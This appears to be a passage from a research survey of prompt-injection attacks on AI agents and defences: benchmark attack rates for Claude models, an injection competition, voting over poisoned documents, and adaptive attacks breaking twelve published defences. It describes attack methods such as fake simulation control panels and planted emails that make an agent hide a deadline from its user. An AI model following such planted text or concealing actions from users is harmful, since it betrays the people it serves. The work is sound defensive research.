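Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their misuse classifiers on but their injection probes off. It tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra protection.

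Fable 5.1's remaining weakness was mostly in computer use, where the 15-attempt attack rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. For an operator whose agent works on a desktop, the risk is about four times the headline figure of 1.0%.

Anthropic reported a 15-attempt figure of 2.0% for Opus 5 in July and 4.8% for the same model in September. Between the two tests, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks from a later round to the July version's 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic also stopped reporting models that had been targets in recent competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals, and dropping those models left more data it could use. The September test also ran with the misuse classifiers and fallback. Anthropic doesn't separate the effects of these changes for Opus 5, but fallback made little difference for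 the two Fable models on this benchmark, so the newer attacks are the more likely cause of the increase.

The 2.0% figure from the July test measured how Opus 5 handled the attacks that people had developed by then. The test was sound, and nobody had retrained the model to be weaker. Anthropic warns that a model can do well on a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

Falling back to another model did not measurably increase attack success on this benchmark. Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 23% of runs. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 served (0.06%), and four succeeded in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 served directly (0.07%). Fable 5 fell back in 60% of runs, and attacks succeeded in 1.13% of the runs its backup served and 1.43% of those it served directly.

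This evidence is weaker than it looks. One successful attack in 1,653 runs is consistent with a true rate for the backup as high as about 0.3%, four times the direct rate. Roughly half the coding runs fell back, compared with under 10% of the others, and coding attacks hardly ever worked on this benchmark. The backup therefore mostly handled scenarios that were easier to defend, which could hide a real difference between the models.

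Because the overall attack rate is a weighted average, fallback hurts only if the backup is worse against the particular attack, so it can look harmless in one test and disastrous in another. Opus 4.8 resisted most of the benchmark's attacks, with a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.5% in July, but it failed in about nine out of ten attempts against the stronger Shade attacker.

### The competition that supplied the method

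*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition whose data CAISI helped to analyse and on which Gray Swan modelled its later rounds. The competition ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and its organisers included the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

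Each of the 41 scenarios began with a conversation, written by the organisers, in which a user asks an agent to do an ordinary task. The participant filled in one piece of outside content, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and the participant writes a marketing email that must make the agent mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list.

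For an attack to count, the agent generally had to take the harmful action and hide the attack from the user in its final reply. A program checked the first condition, and a language model judged the second. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because people usually read only the final reply, and the log of an agent's actions is too long for most of them to check. The competition therefore undercounts attacks that would have caused harm before the user noticed them.

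The participants had advantages that most attackers lack. They could see the whole conversation so far, and they knew the exact tool call their attack had to trigger. They could also test an attack privately and submit it only once it seemed to work, although the success rates count the private tests as attempts.

Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. But they broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, excluding the four scenarios of a trial round. More capable models weren't reliably safer, since the correlation between robustness and scores on a difficult science test was weak and statistically insignificant. Each company's training methods seemed to matter more.

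For most models, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate. They would have become rarer over time if participants had been using up a limited supply of weaknesses. For a few models, successes came faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone found a method that worked and others reused it.

In one such method, the attacker told the model that it was inside a simulation, like the *Star Trek* holodeck, and supplied a fake control panel. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical versions, which succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models.

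Attacks on strong models also worked well on weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of those that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses would therefore do better to write attacks for the model that is hardest to break.

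When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model, Claude and GPT models failed again at least half of the time. A rate of 0.5% means that a participant needed about 200 attempts, on average, to find an attack on Opus 4.5, but that attack would then work on most later tries. The average rate therefore mainly measures how many attempts it takes to find a working attack, which an attacker has to do only once.

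Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how often such attacks succeed, because of the information they gave participants. That is reasonable for a typical attacker with less information, but it doesn't hold for a more skilled one, since the average includes thousands of attempts by beginners and a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They also caution against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use, and recommend protections outside the model that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted input from controlling it.

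### Desktops and browsers

Shade also attacked agents that operate a desktop, in 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts, one of them through the backup model. The attack success rate against Fable 5 was 2.50%, with successes in 6 scenarios. Sonnet 5, by far the most robust model in the coding tests, had a similar rate of 2.25%, with successes in 4 scenarios. A model's rate in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of its rate in another.

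A mistake in the earlier tests shows how sensitive these rates are to settings. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" for the newest Claude models had used thinking, because the default had changed. In July, Anthropic had reported that attacks on Opus 5 without thinking succeeded in 0.39% of desktop attempts and in 1 of 14 scenarios. The corrected September figure, which also includes fallbacks, was 3.57%, with successes in 4 scenarios. With thinking, 5 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Against the stronger coding attacker, thinking cut Sonnet 5's rate from 40.30% to 19.47%, but Opus 5 did slightly worse with thinking than without it.

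The browser test comes closest to real product conditions because it runs inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product whose agent can use a web browser. It has 110 environments with 10 attempts in each. Anthropic compared the bare model with auto mode, its strongest set of protections, which combines the injection probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so the bare configuration exists only for testing.

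| Model | No safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Opus 5 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28%, 2 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5 | 6.04%, 18 of 110 | 0.09%, 1 of 110 |

Fable 5.1 fell back to another model in 16% of attempts, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks against the bare configuration. Opus 4.8 handled 11% of attempts and accounted for 20 of the successes. These shares imply an attack success rate of about 17% for Opus 4.8, compared with about 1% when Fable 5.1 answered itself. The one attack that got through auto mode, against Fable 5, also came after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

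### Whether a low rate is enough

Some people at Anthropic and in the press see these results as grounds for treating prompt injection as a rate that developers can keep reducing, much as banks accept some card fraud and spend money to reduce it. The trend partly supports this view. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the browser attack success rate without safeguards was 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic described in May 2026. Two months later, the attack success rate for Opus 5 was 3.70% on a test of 129 environments. With auto mode, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of them.

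Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, saying he is most excited that Opus 5 is "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder went further with its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

Anthropic makes a narrower argument. Its Shade tests let the attacker train on the exact scenarios and make 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and each failed attempt makes discovery more likely. Their success rates should therefore be closer to the first-attempt figures, which are a fraction of a percent for the newest models. Anthropic also checked every successful browser attack by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. An operator can reasonably accept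 the remaining risk if attacks rarely work, do little damage when they do, and put the attacker at risk of discovery.

This argument is much weaker for an attacker who can practise elsewhere than for one who has a single target and must practise on it. Anyone can buy access to the same public models and test a planted instruction in private, where the target's alarms can't detect the failures. An earlier version of Shade learned on older Claude models and still succeeded against newer ones. The attacker also doesn't need many attempts per target because, according to Anthropic's card, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

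Security specialists have long objected to percentages of this kind. In his 2025 essay on the lethal trifecta, Willison wrote that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security because attackers will look for the other 5%. A reader replying to Schneier's 2026 post, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, objected that people will always find vulnerabilities and exploit them.

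Suppose a company runs Opus 5 with probes and expects 10,000 poisoned files a year. At the 0.39% rate measured in coding tests with the earlier attacker, it would plan for 39 successful attacks. At the 18.21% rate measured with the stronger one, it would have 1,821. A rate measured in July depends on the attackers of July, and the company can't control how quickly they improve, though Anthropic may well be right that few real attackers are as well prepared as the stronger Shade. A jump in successful attacks can also be harder to recover from than a jump in bank fraud, because banks can usually reverse payments but nobody can take back a leaked password.

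No attack succeeded in the browser test's 110 environments, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of such environments, with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, which Anthropic developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused on the newer models without revising them to get past auto mode.

Each of Anthropic's tests leaves out either the best attacker or the best defence. Anthropic tested the stronger Shade against the injection probes in coding tasks, but not against the classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. It tested auto mode, which includes both defences, only against the reused browser attacks. Running the stronger attacker against auto mode, with time to train on it, would give better evidence of whether the low rate will last than another result of zero on the existing set.

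## Majority voting: a million steps without error, and votes over poisoned documents

Voting can make a fairly reliable model extremely reliable if its errors are accidental. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to complete a task of more than a million steps without a mistake. No outsider could write any of the text that the model read in that experiment. When several copies of a model vote on text that an attacker wrote, the same arithmetic can make the wrong answer almost certain.

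### A million moves of a puzzle

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The goal is to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually write out the full list of moves for five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks. One wrong move ruins the solution, and a model that gets 1% of moves wrong makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

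Meyerson and colleagues therefore used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a fixed procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model returned the next move and the new positions, which the program copied into the next prompt. No prompt included a long history, which tends to make models less reliable.

For each move, the program collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. The researchers set k to 3, so the program stopped if the first three answers matched but kept asking if the first four split 3 to 1.

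The program also rejected any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format before counting it, and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model made an early mistake and then repeated itself until it ran out of space.

Discarding long or badly formatted answers mattered mainly because they tended to occur on the same moves. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in 1,000, the first two answers would both be wrong on only about one move in the whole puzzle. This happened much more often when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

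The system ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and made every move correctly. Nearly all moves needed only a few votes, but one needed 18. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and on that move some answers mistook the first disk in the list for the top one. Two of the published answers make this mistake and choose the same illegal move but record the new positions differently. The program counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes.

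Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. They also gave the model the procedure to follow, so their result is about reliably executing simple, known steps. They leave open how many real tasks can be divided this way.

### Why a lead of three votes is enough

Suppose the answers are independent, each is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same. Meyerson and colleagues treat identical wrong answers as the worst case, because wrong votes do less harm when they are split among different answers.

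Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. If it contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k right ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Now replace each right vote with a wrong one and each wrong vote with a right one. The wrong answer wins this new sequence by k, and its probability is (1 − p)^(n+k) × p^n. The original sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the new one, whatever n is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such partner, so the same ratio holds for the totals:

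P(right answer wins) / P(wrong answer wins) = (p / (1 − p))^k

One of the two eventually wins, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and therefore:

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 99% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves. That gives only a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error, but increasing k to 4 raises it to 99%. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting can handle such long tasks.

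The formula is symmetrical, so voting also magnifies an attacker's advantage once p falls below 50%.

| Chance that one answer is right | Vote is right, k = 3 | Vote is right, k = 5 | Average number of votes, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.998% | 3.7 |
| 60% | 77% | 88% | 8.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 9.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 1.4% | 6.4 |
| 10% | 0.14% | 0.002% | 3.7 |

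If planted text cuts p to 30%, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer only 7% of the time. If the operator responds by requiring a lead of five, that falls to 1.4%. Meyerson and colleagues state that their method requires the right answer to be likely and no wrong answer to be more likely.

A long vote can warn of an attack, but only one of moderate strength. At p = 30% the average vote takes twice as many answers as usual, so the operator might send the case to a person. At p = 10% the vote ends as quickly as at 90%, but with the wrong answer far ahead. The checks on length and format don't help much either, because a supplier who wants an agent to pay a false total has good reason to make the agent's answer short and correctly formatted.

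### Voters that read the same text

Copies of a model that read the same poisoned invoice tend to fail together, as in the earlier example of three readings, so an operator can't rely on an average error rate in the formula.

Suppose a single reading is right 99% of the time on ordinary invoices and 30% of the time on poisoned ones, and one invoice in 1,000 is poisoned. An operator who puts the average error rate, 1.07%, into the formula with k = 3 would expect one wrong payment in about 800,000 invoices. The true rate is about one in 1,080, because voting removes nearly all the accidental errors but still gives the wrong answer on 93% of poisoned invoices.

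Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, so that one unlucky wording cannot mislead every voter. This is a sensible remedy for a move like the one that took 18 votes. It is weaker against an attacker, because the operator can reword only the operator's own part of the prompt, and every voter still reads the planted line. The SecInfer defence, which varied the system prompts, reduced attack success, but it relied on the attacker's task being different from the user's.

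The operator could also use a different model for each vote, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of such questions. More accurate models tended to agree more often when they were wrong, so an operator who chooses the best available models may get less variety than expected.

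*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had picked among these at random, we would expect about 23% to choose the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The researchers attribute the vote's lower score to shared errors. Giving weaker models an equal vote may also explain some of the gap.

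Nobody tried to cause these errors, but an attacker can look for text that works on several models at once. In the hijacking competition, the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. If three other models followed such an attack independently at those rates, a majority of them would follow it 41% to 91% of the time.

A company could instead require all the models to agree, and send any disagreement to a person. One resistant model would then be enough to stop an attack, though any disagreement the attacker caused would delay the work.

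Some research on groups of agents reports much better results, but under easier conditions. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of seven could reach the right answer with six faulty members, far beyond the classical limit for Byzantine agreement. The study used ten selected questions per task, and the faulty members were weaker models that no attacker had steered through a shared document.

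### One vote for each document

Voting does help against an attacker if each voter reads a different document. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea in RobustRAG, a defence for systems that, like Copilot, use retrieval-augmented generation. Ordinary systems put all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a single poisoned passage can influence how the model treats the others. RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each passage separately, so that a poisoned passage can corrupt only its own answer, and then combines the answers.

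The guarantee is easiest to see for a multiple-choice question. Suppose the search returns ten passages and the attacker can insert one more at any rank, with any content. This pushes the original tenth passage off the list and leaves nine honest ones. If six of those support option A, two support option B and one contains no answer, A leads by four votes. The attacker can add only one vote to B, so A still wins.

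In general, if an attacker can insert m passages, the result is safe whenever the leading option among the remaining honest passages is ahead by more than m votes. This holds whatever the attacker writes, even if they know the defence, because the proof depends only on how many votes they have.

An operator can apply similar arithmetic to a live vote. If at most m of the passages are poisoned and the winner leads by more than m votes, the same option would have won without the poisoned passages. That option may still be wrong, because the unpoisoned passages may contain errors.

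Free-form answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues propose two solutions. In the first, the program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage. In the second, the program adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each next token when it reads each passage separately, so each passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

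To compute a guarantee for the keyword method, the program works out which keywords the attacker could add or leave out. It generates an answer for every combination and records the worst one. If there are too many combinations to try, it counts the question as unprotected.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, an old open-weight model, using the keyword method and ten passages from Google Search. The first two tasks are sets of 100 questions, scored by the percentage of correct answers. In the third, the model wrote 50 short biographies, which another model scored out of 100. In the attack columns, one passage contains a planted instruction.

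| Task | No defence, no attack | No defence, attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, attack | Guaranteed against any one poisoned passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 61 | 1 | 64 | 64 | 34 |
| Natural Questions | 57 | 2 | 56 | 55 | 31 |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 18.2 | 62.2 | 59.2 | 46.4 |

On the two sets of questions, separate answers barely reduced accuracy and nearly cancelled the attack. The guaranteed accuracy is much lower on both sets. RobustRAG got 64% of the RealtimeQA questions right under this attack, but the proof covers only 34%. For the 30% it got right without a guarantee, a cleverer attacker might succeed, or the proof might be too cautious. The guarantee was much stronger for multiple-choice questions, at 69%, because votes for fixed options need no interpretation.

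The defended system still gave the attacker's chosen answer to up to 15% of the questions in these experiments. The keyword threshold may explain some of these cases. In the short-answer settings, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers, not counting passages with no relevant information. If only five passages produce an answer, one poisoned passage is enough for its keyword to be kept.

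The score on biographies fell by about 10 points because a list of keywords is a poor summary of someone's life. The second method lost only 1.2 points on the same task in its most accurate setting, but its guaranteed score was lower, at 38.8. Xiang and colleagues also found that, with another model, Mistral-7B, the defence took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary answer.

The method suits questions that a single document can answer, and Xiang and colleagues leave questions that require several documents to future work. Its guarantee covers only the final answer. If the model could send an email or load an image while reading a document, a poisoned document could do damage before the vote, so the model should have no tools at that stage. Reading documents separately does limit leaks, because a model that reads only the question and one outside document has no other documents to reveal.

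### How many poisoned documents a vote can tolerate

RobustRAG's guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten passages are poisoned, since the clean ones can no longer outnumber them. In practice the limit is often lower, because many clean passages don't contain the answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) checked the search results for three sets of questions and found that only 26%, 31% and 19% of the documents contained the correct answer word for word. If three of ten documents contain the correct answer, three poisoned ones can tie the vote and four can win it.

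ReliabilityRAG also begins by answering from each document separately. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, then compares every pair of answers. The program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and if several sets tie, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model reads the documents in that set together and writes the final answer.

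Because the model reads full documents at the end, ReliabilityRAG loses much less on long answers than RobustRAG does. With GPT-4o mini, biographies scored 81 without a defence, 80.1 with ReliabilityRAG and 61.2 with RobustRAG. When the lowest-ranked of ten documents contained a planted instruction, the score without a defence fell to 9.8, compared with 79 for ReliabilityRAG and 61.4 for RobustRAG.

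If the contradiction model never makes a mistake, the program keeps exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority. Shen and colleagues prove that even if the model makes mistakes, the chance of keeping a poisoned document becomes very small as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are poisoned and the error rates stay below certain limits. They also simulated smaller sets, with a contradiction model that missed 20% or 40% of the conflicts between honest and poisoned documents. The risk stayed near zero for up to about three poisoned documents out of 10, or seven out of 20.

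This proof assumes that the contradiction model's errors are independent from pair to pair. That assumption suits faults that no attacker controls, but an attacker may be able to break it, because a wording that hides one poisoned answer's conflict with an honest answer would probably hide its conflict with others too. The contradiction model that Shen and colleagues used was right about 91% of the time on ordinary test pairs and 70.2% of the time on a test set designed to be difficult.

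The final step adds another risk. A poisoned document could yield an honest answer when read alone but contain an instruction that takes effect only when other documents are present. The document would pass the filter, and the main model would then read it with the others. RobustRAG's keyword method avoids this risk because its final prompt contains no documents, but it loses more detail for the same reason.

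Shen and colleagues tested attacks on several documents at once, after replacing irrelevant documents with reworded copies of relevant ones. With four of ten documents poisoned, ReliabilityRAG still answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with about 26% for RobustRAG. The poisoned documents were always the lowest-ranked ones, which suits ReliabilityRAG because it favours high-ranked documents.

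For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs from 50 documents, with each document 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it, and compare the answers from the pairs. An attacker who controls the bottom 20 documents has 40% of the list but less than 4% of the weight, while the top document alone has about 10%. Weighting by rank therefore protects against an attacker who can't raise a page's rank, but much less against one who is good at search engine optimisation. With 50 documents and the poisoned one at the top, attackers succeeded more often against this method than against RobustRAG.

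Other designs also combine answers from groups of documents, which raises accuracy but lets one poisoned document affect several answers. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several groups of three from eight retrieved texts, and its standard test poisons one of the eight. Each random group then has a 37.5% chance of containing the poisoned text, so most groups are clean. With two poisoned texts, the chance of containing at least one rises to 64%. *RAGSentinel* (2026) instead estimates what the honest texts support with a geometric median, a kind of average that a few extreme points can't move far. It also depends on most of the texts being honest.

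Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of poisoned documents before any vote. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes two defences for that stage, when the software chooses which documents to retrieve.

### One author, many documents

All these guarantees depend on how many documents are poisoned, and a single attacker can write several. Generating extra documents with a language model costs almost nothing. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person poses as many.

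In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) tested poisoned passages that were worded differently so they wouldn't look like copies. For each of 2,982 questions, they had a small model write six passages supporting the same wrong answer. They added these to the candidates that the search software ranked, and on average about four of the six reached the top ten.

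A simple defence is to remove near-duplicates. Lee and Kim tested a filter that flags passages that share at least 60% of their words. It caught every group of near-identical copies and none of the reworded groups. A second filter compared the passages' embeddings, and the table shows how often it flagged reworded groups and pairs of honest passages on the same topic.

| Similarity needed to flag a pair | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs wrongly flagged |
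|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle setting looks useful, but Lee and Kim didn't test attackers who adapted their wording to this filter.

Rewording also made the planted passages more persuasive. In a test on 500 questions, Qwen2.5-72B read six planted passages along with two that supported the right answer and two others. It gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were near-identical copies and 22.8% of the time when they were worded differently. With the copies, it mostly declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer.

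In the more realistic test, where the search software chose the ten passages, five models gave the attacker's answer to between 15% and 22% of the questions, up from about 1% without an attack. These models read all ten passages together, and Lee and Kim did not test defences that read them separately. A plain vote over separate answers might well do worse. If four of the ten passages are planted and a quarter of the other six contain the right answer, the attacker's answer gets four votes and the right answer gets one or two.

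*GuardRAG* (2026) groups the retrieved documents by meaning and removes groups that look coordinated, so it treats agreement as a warning, whereas RobustRAG counts it as support. The paper acknowledges that a few poisoned documents may not form a visible pattern, and that honest documents that agree closely can look like a coordinated attack. For example, ten newspapers may report the same election result because it is true.

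The text of the documents often can't settle which explanation is correct, so the operator needs to know who wrote them. A system could give one vote to each publisher instead of each page, but an attacker can register many websites, and a seller may be able to plant pages about its own products on sites it doesn't own. The system therefore has to tie votes to something that is hard to obtain, such as an established reputation or a place on a list that the operator checks by hand.

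A vote over documents doesn't help the invoice agent at first, because the supplier wrote the only document. The company can add a second source by having the program compare the bank account on the invoice with the one the company recorded when it approved the supplier. This comparison helps more than any number of additional readings of the invoice, because the supplier cannot edit the company's record.

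## Twelve defences retested against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of existing attacks, which can badly mislead them about how well it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, retested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. In the retest, attacks on most of the twelve succeeded more than 90% of the time.

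### The retest

Ten of the defences protect against prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect chatbots against jailbreaks. The automated attacks all repeated the same cycle of writing a text, seeing how the defended system responded, and using the result to write a better one. More than 500 people also competed to hijack defended agents for $20,000 in prizes. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack can exploit an automatic grader's mistakes.

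The table shows how the seven defences that work alongside any model did on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts and could query the system up to 800 times per scenario. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed when nobody attacked it.

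| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
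| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON. On GPT-5 Mini it failed every time even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. The adaptive attack broke the undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios. Some defences lowered that rate a little, and Spotlighting cut it to 47%, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would raise it again.

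People did better than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best participant among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Even the success rates in the table's adaptive column are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

### Why each kind of defence failed

Prompting defences change the wording around the untrusted text. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both aim to keep the model on the user's task, but many successful attacks presented the attacker's action as a step that task required. Repeating the request doesn't stop an agent that accepts the extra step as part of its task. RPO, which adds wording that a program has optimised to block harmful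 requests, did no better, with attacks succeeding 96% to 98% of the time.

Other defences trained the model itself on examples of attacks. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the adaptive search reached 96%. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case tested, and Circuit Breakers failed on all the harmful requests. Many of the successful texts imitated messages from the system. The models had learned to resist attacks like their training examples, but the attackers wrote different ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers had the same problem. Training made them robust only when it included a search for new attacks at each step, and then only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

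A filter is a separate classifier placed before or after the model. It is also a neural network, so an attacker can search for text that gets past both. Many of the winning texts looked like ordinary office notes, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block real ones. False alarms from Protect AI and PIGuard had already cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Google also got false matches when it searched public web pages for planted instructions, because many of the matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about the subject. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which gives a filter no telltale phrase to look for. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either, much as the layers in Copilot failed together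 against EchoLeak.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text if the detector fails. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. The retest found texts that let the detector repeat the key but still redefined the main model's task. The main model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have without a defence.

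MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from planted text, since the second run didn't include the user's request. This assumes that planted text has the same effect in both runs. On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, an attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios, because some texts worked only in the first run. An attack that used MELON's published design to search for such texts succeeded in 95%.

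### What a fixed test measures

Suppose a company tests its filter on 1,000 past attacks and the filter catches 990. If next year's 10,000 attacks resemble the old ones, about 100 will get through. But an attacker who finds a wording the filter misses can send it 10,000 times, and every copy will get through. This raises the miss rate from 1% to 100% without any change to the filter.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who only guesses will almost certainly find a wording that works within 500 tries, and feedback makes the search much shorter. In the scenarios where the adaptive search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence and between 21 and 46 with a filter.

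The 1% miss rate is an average over a list, so it is a sound estimate for benign faults, which don't react to the filter. Adding the ten missed attacks to the filter's training data raises its score on the same list, perhaps to 100%, but an attacker needs only one new attack that the filter misses.

Published lists of attacks are especially weak tests because they are small, contain attacks that worked on earlier models, and often resemble the examples developers train on. Nasr and colleagues found that defences reporting near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. A fixed test is still useful because a defence that fails it is certainly weak. Passing an adaptive test is better evidence but still doesn't prove that a defence is safe. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is try hard to break a defence and fail.

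### Training a model to ignore injected text

Some later defences still use fixed tests. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that trains a model to act as if planted text were absent. The method starts with two copies of the same model. One copy stays unchanged and invents small tool-use tasks, solves them, and writes instructions to plant in the tool outputs. The other copy learns to continue each task exactly as the unchanged copy did without the planted instructions.

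At each token, training reduces the distance between two probability distributions:

D(q, p) = the sum over all tokens v of q(v) × log(q(v) / p(v))

Here q(v) is the probability that the fixed copy gives token v after reading the clean text, and p(v) is the probability that the trained copy gives the same token after reading either the clean text or the version with planted instructions. The distance is zero only if the two distributions match, so ideally the trained copy behaves the same way with or without the planted instructions.

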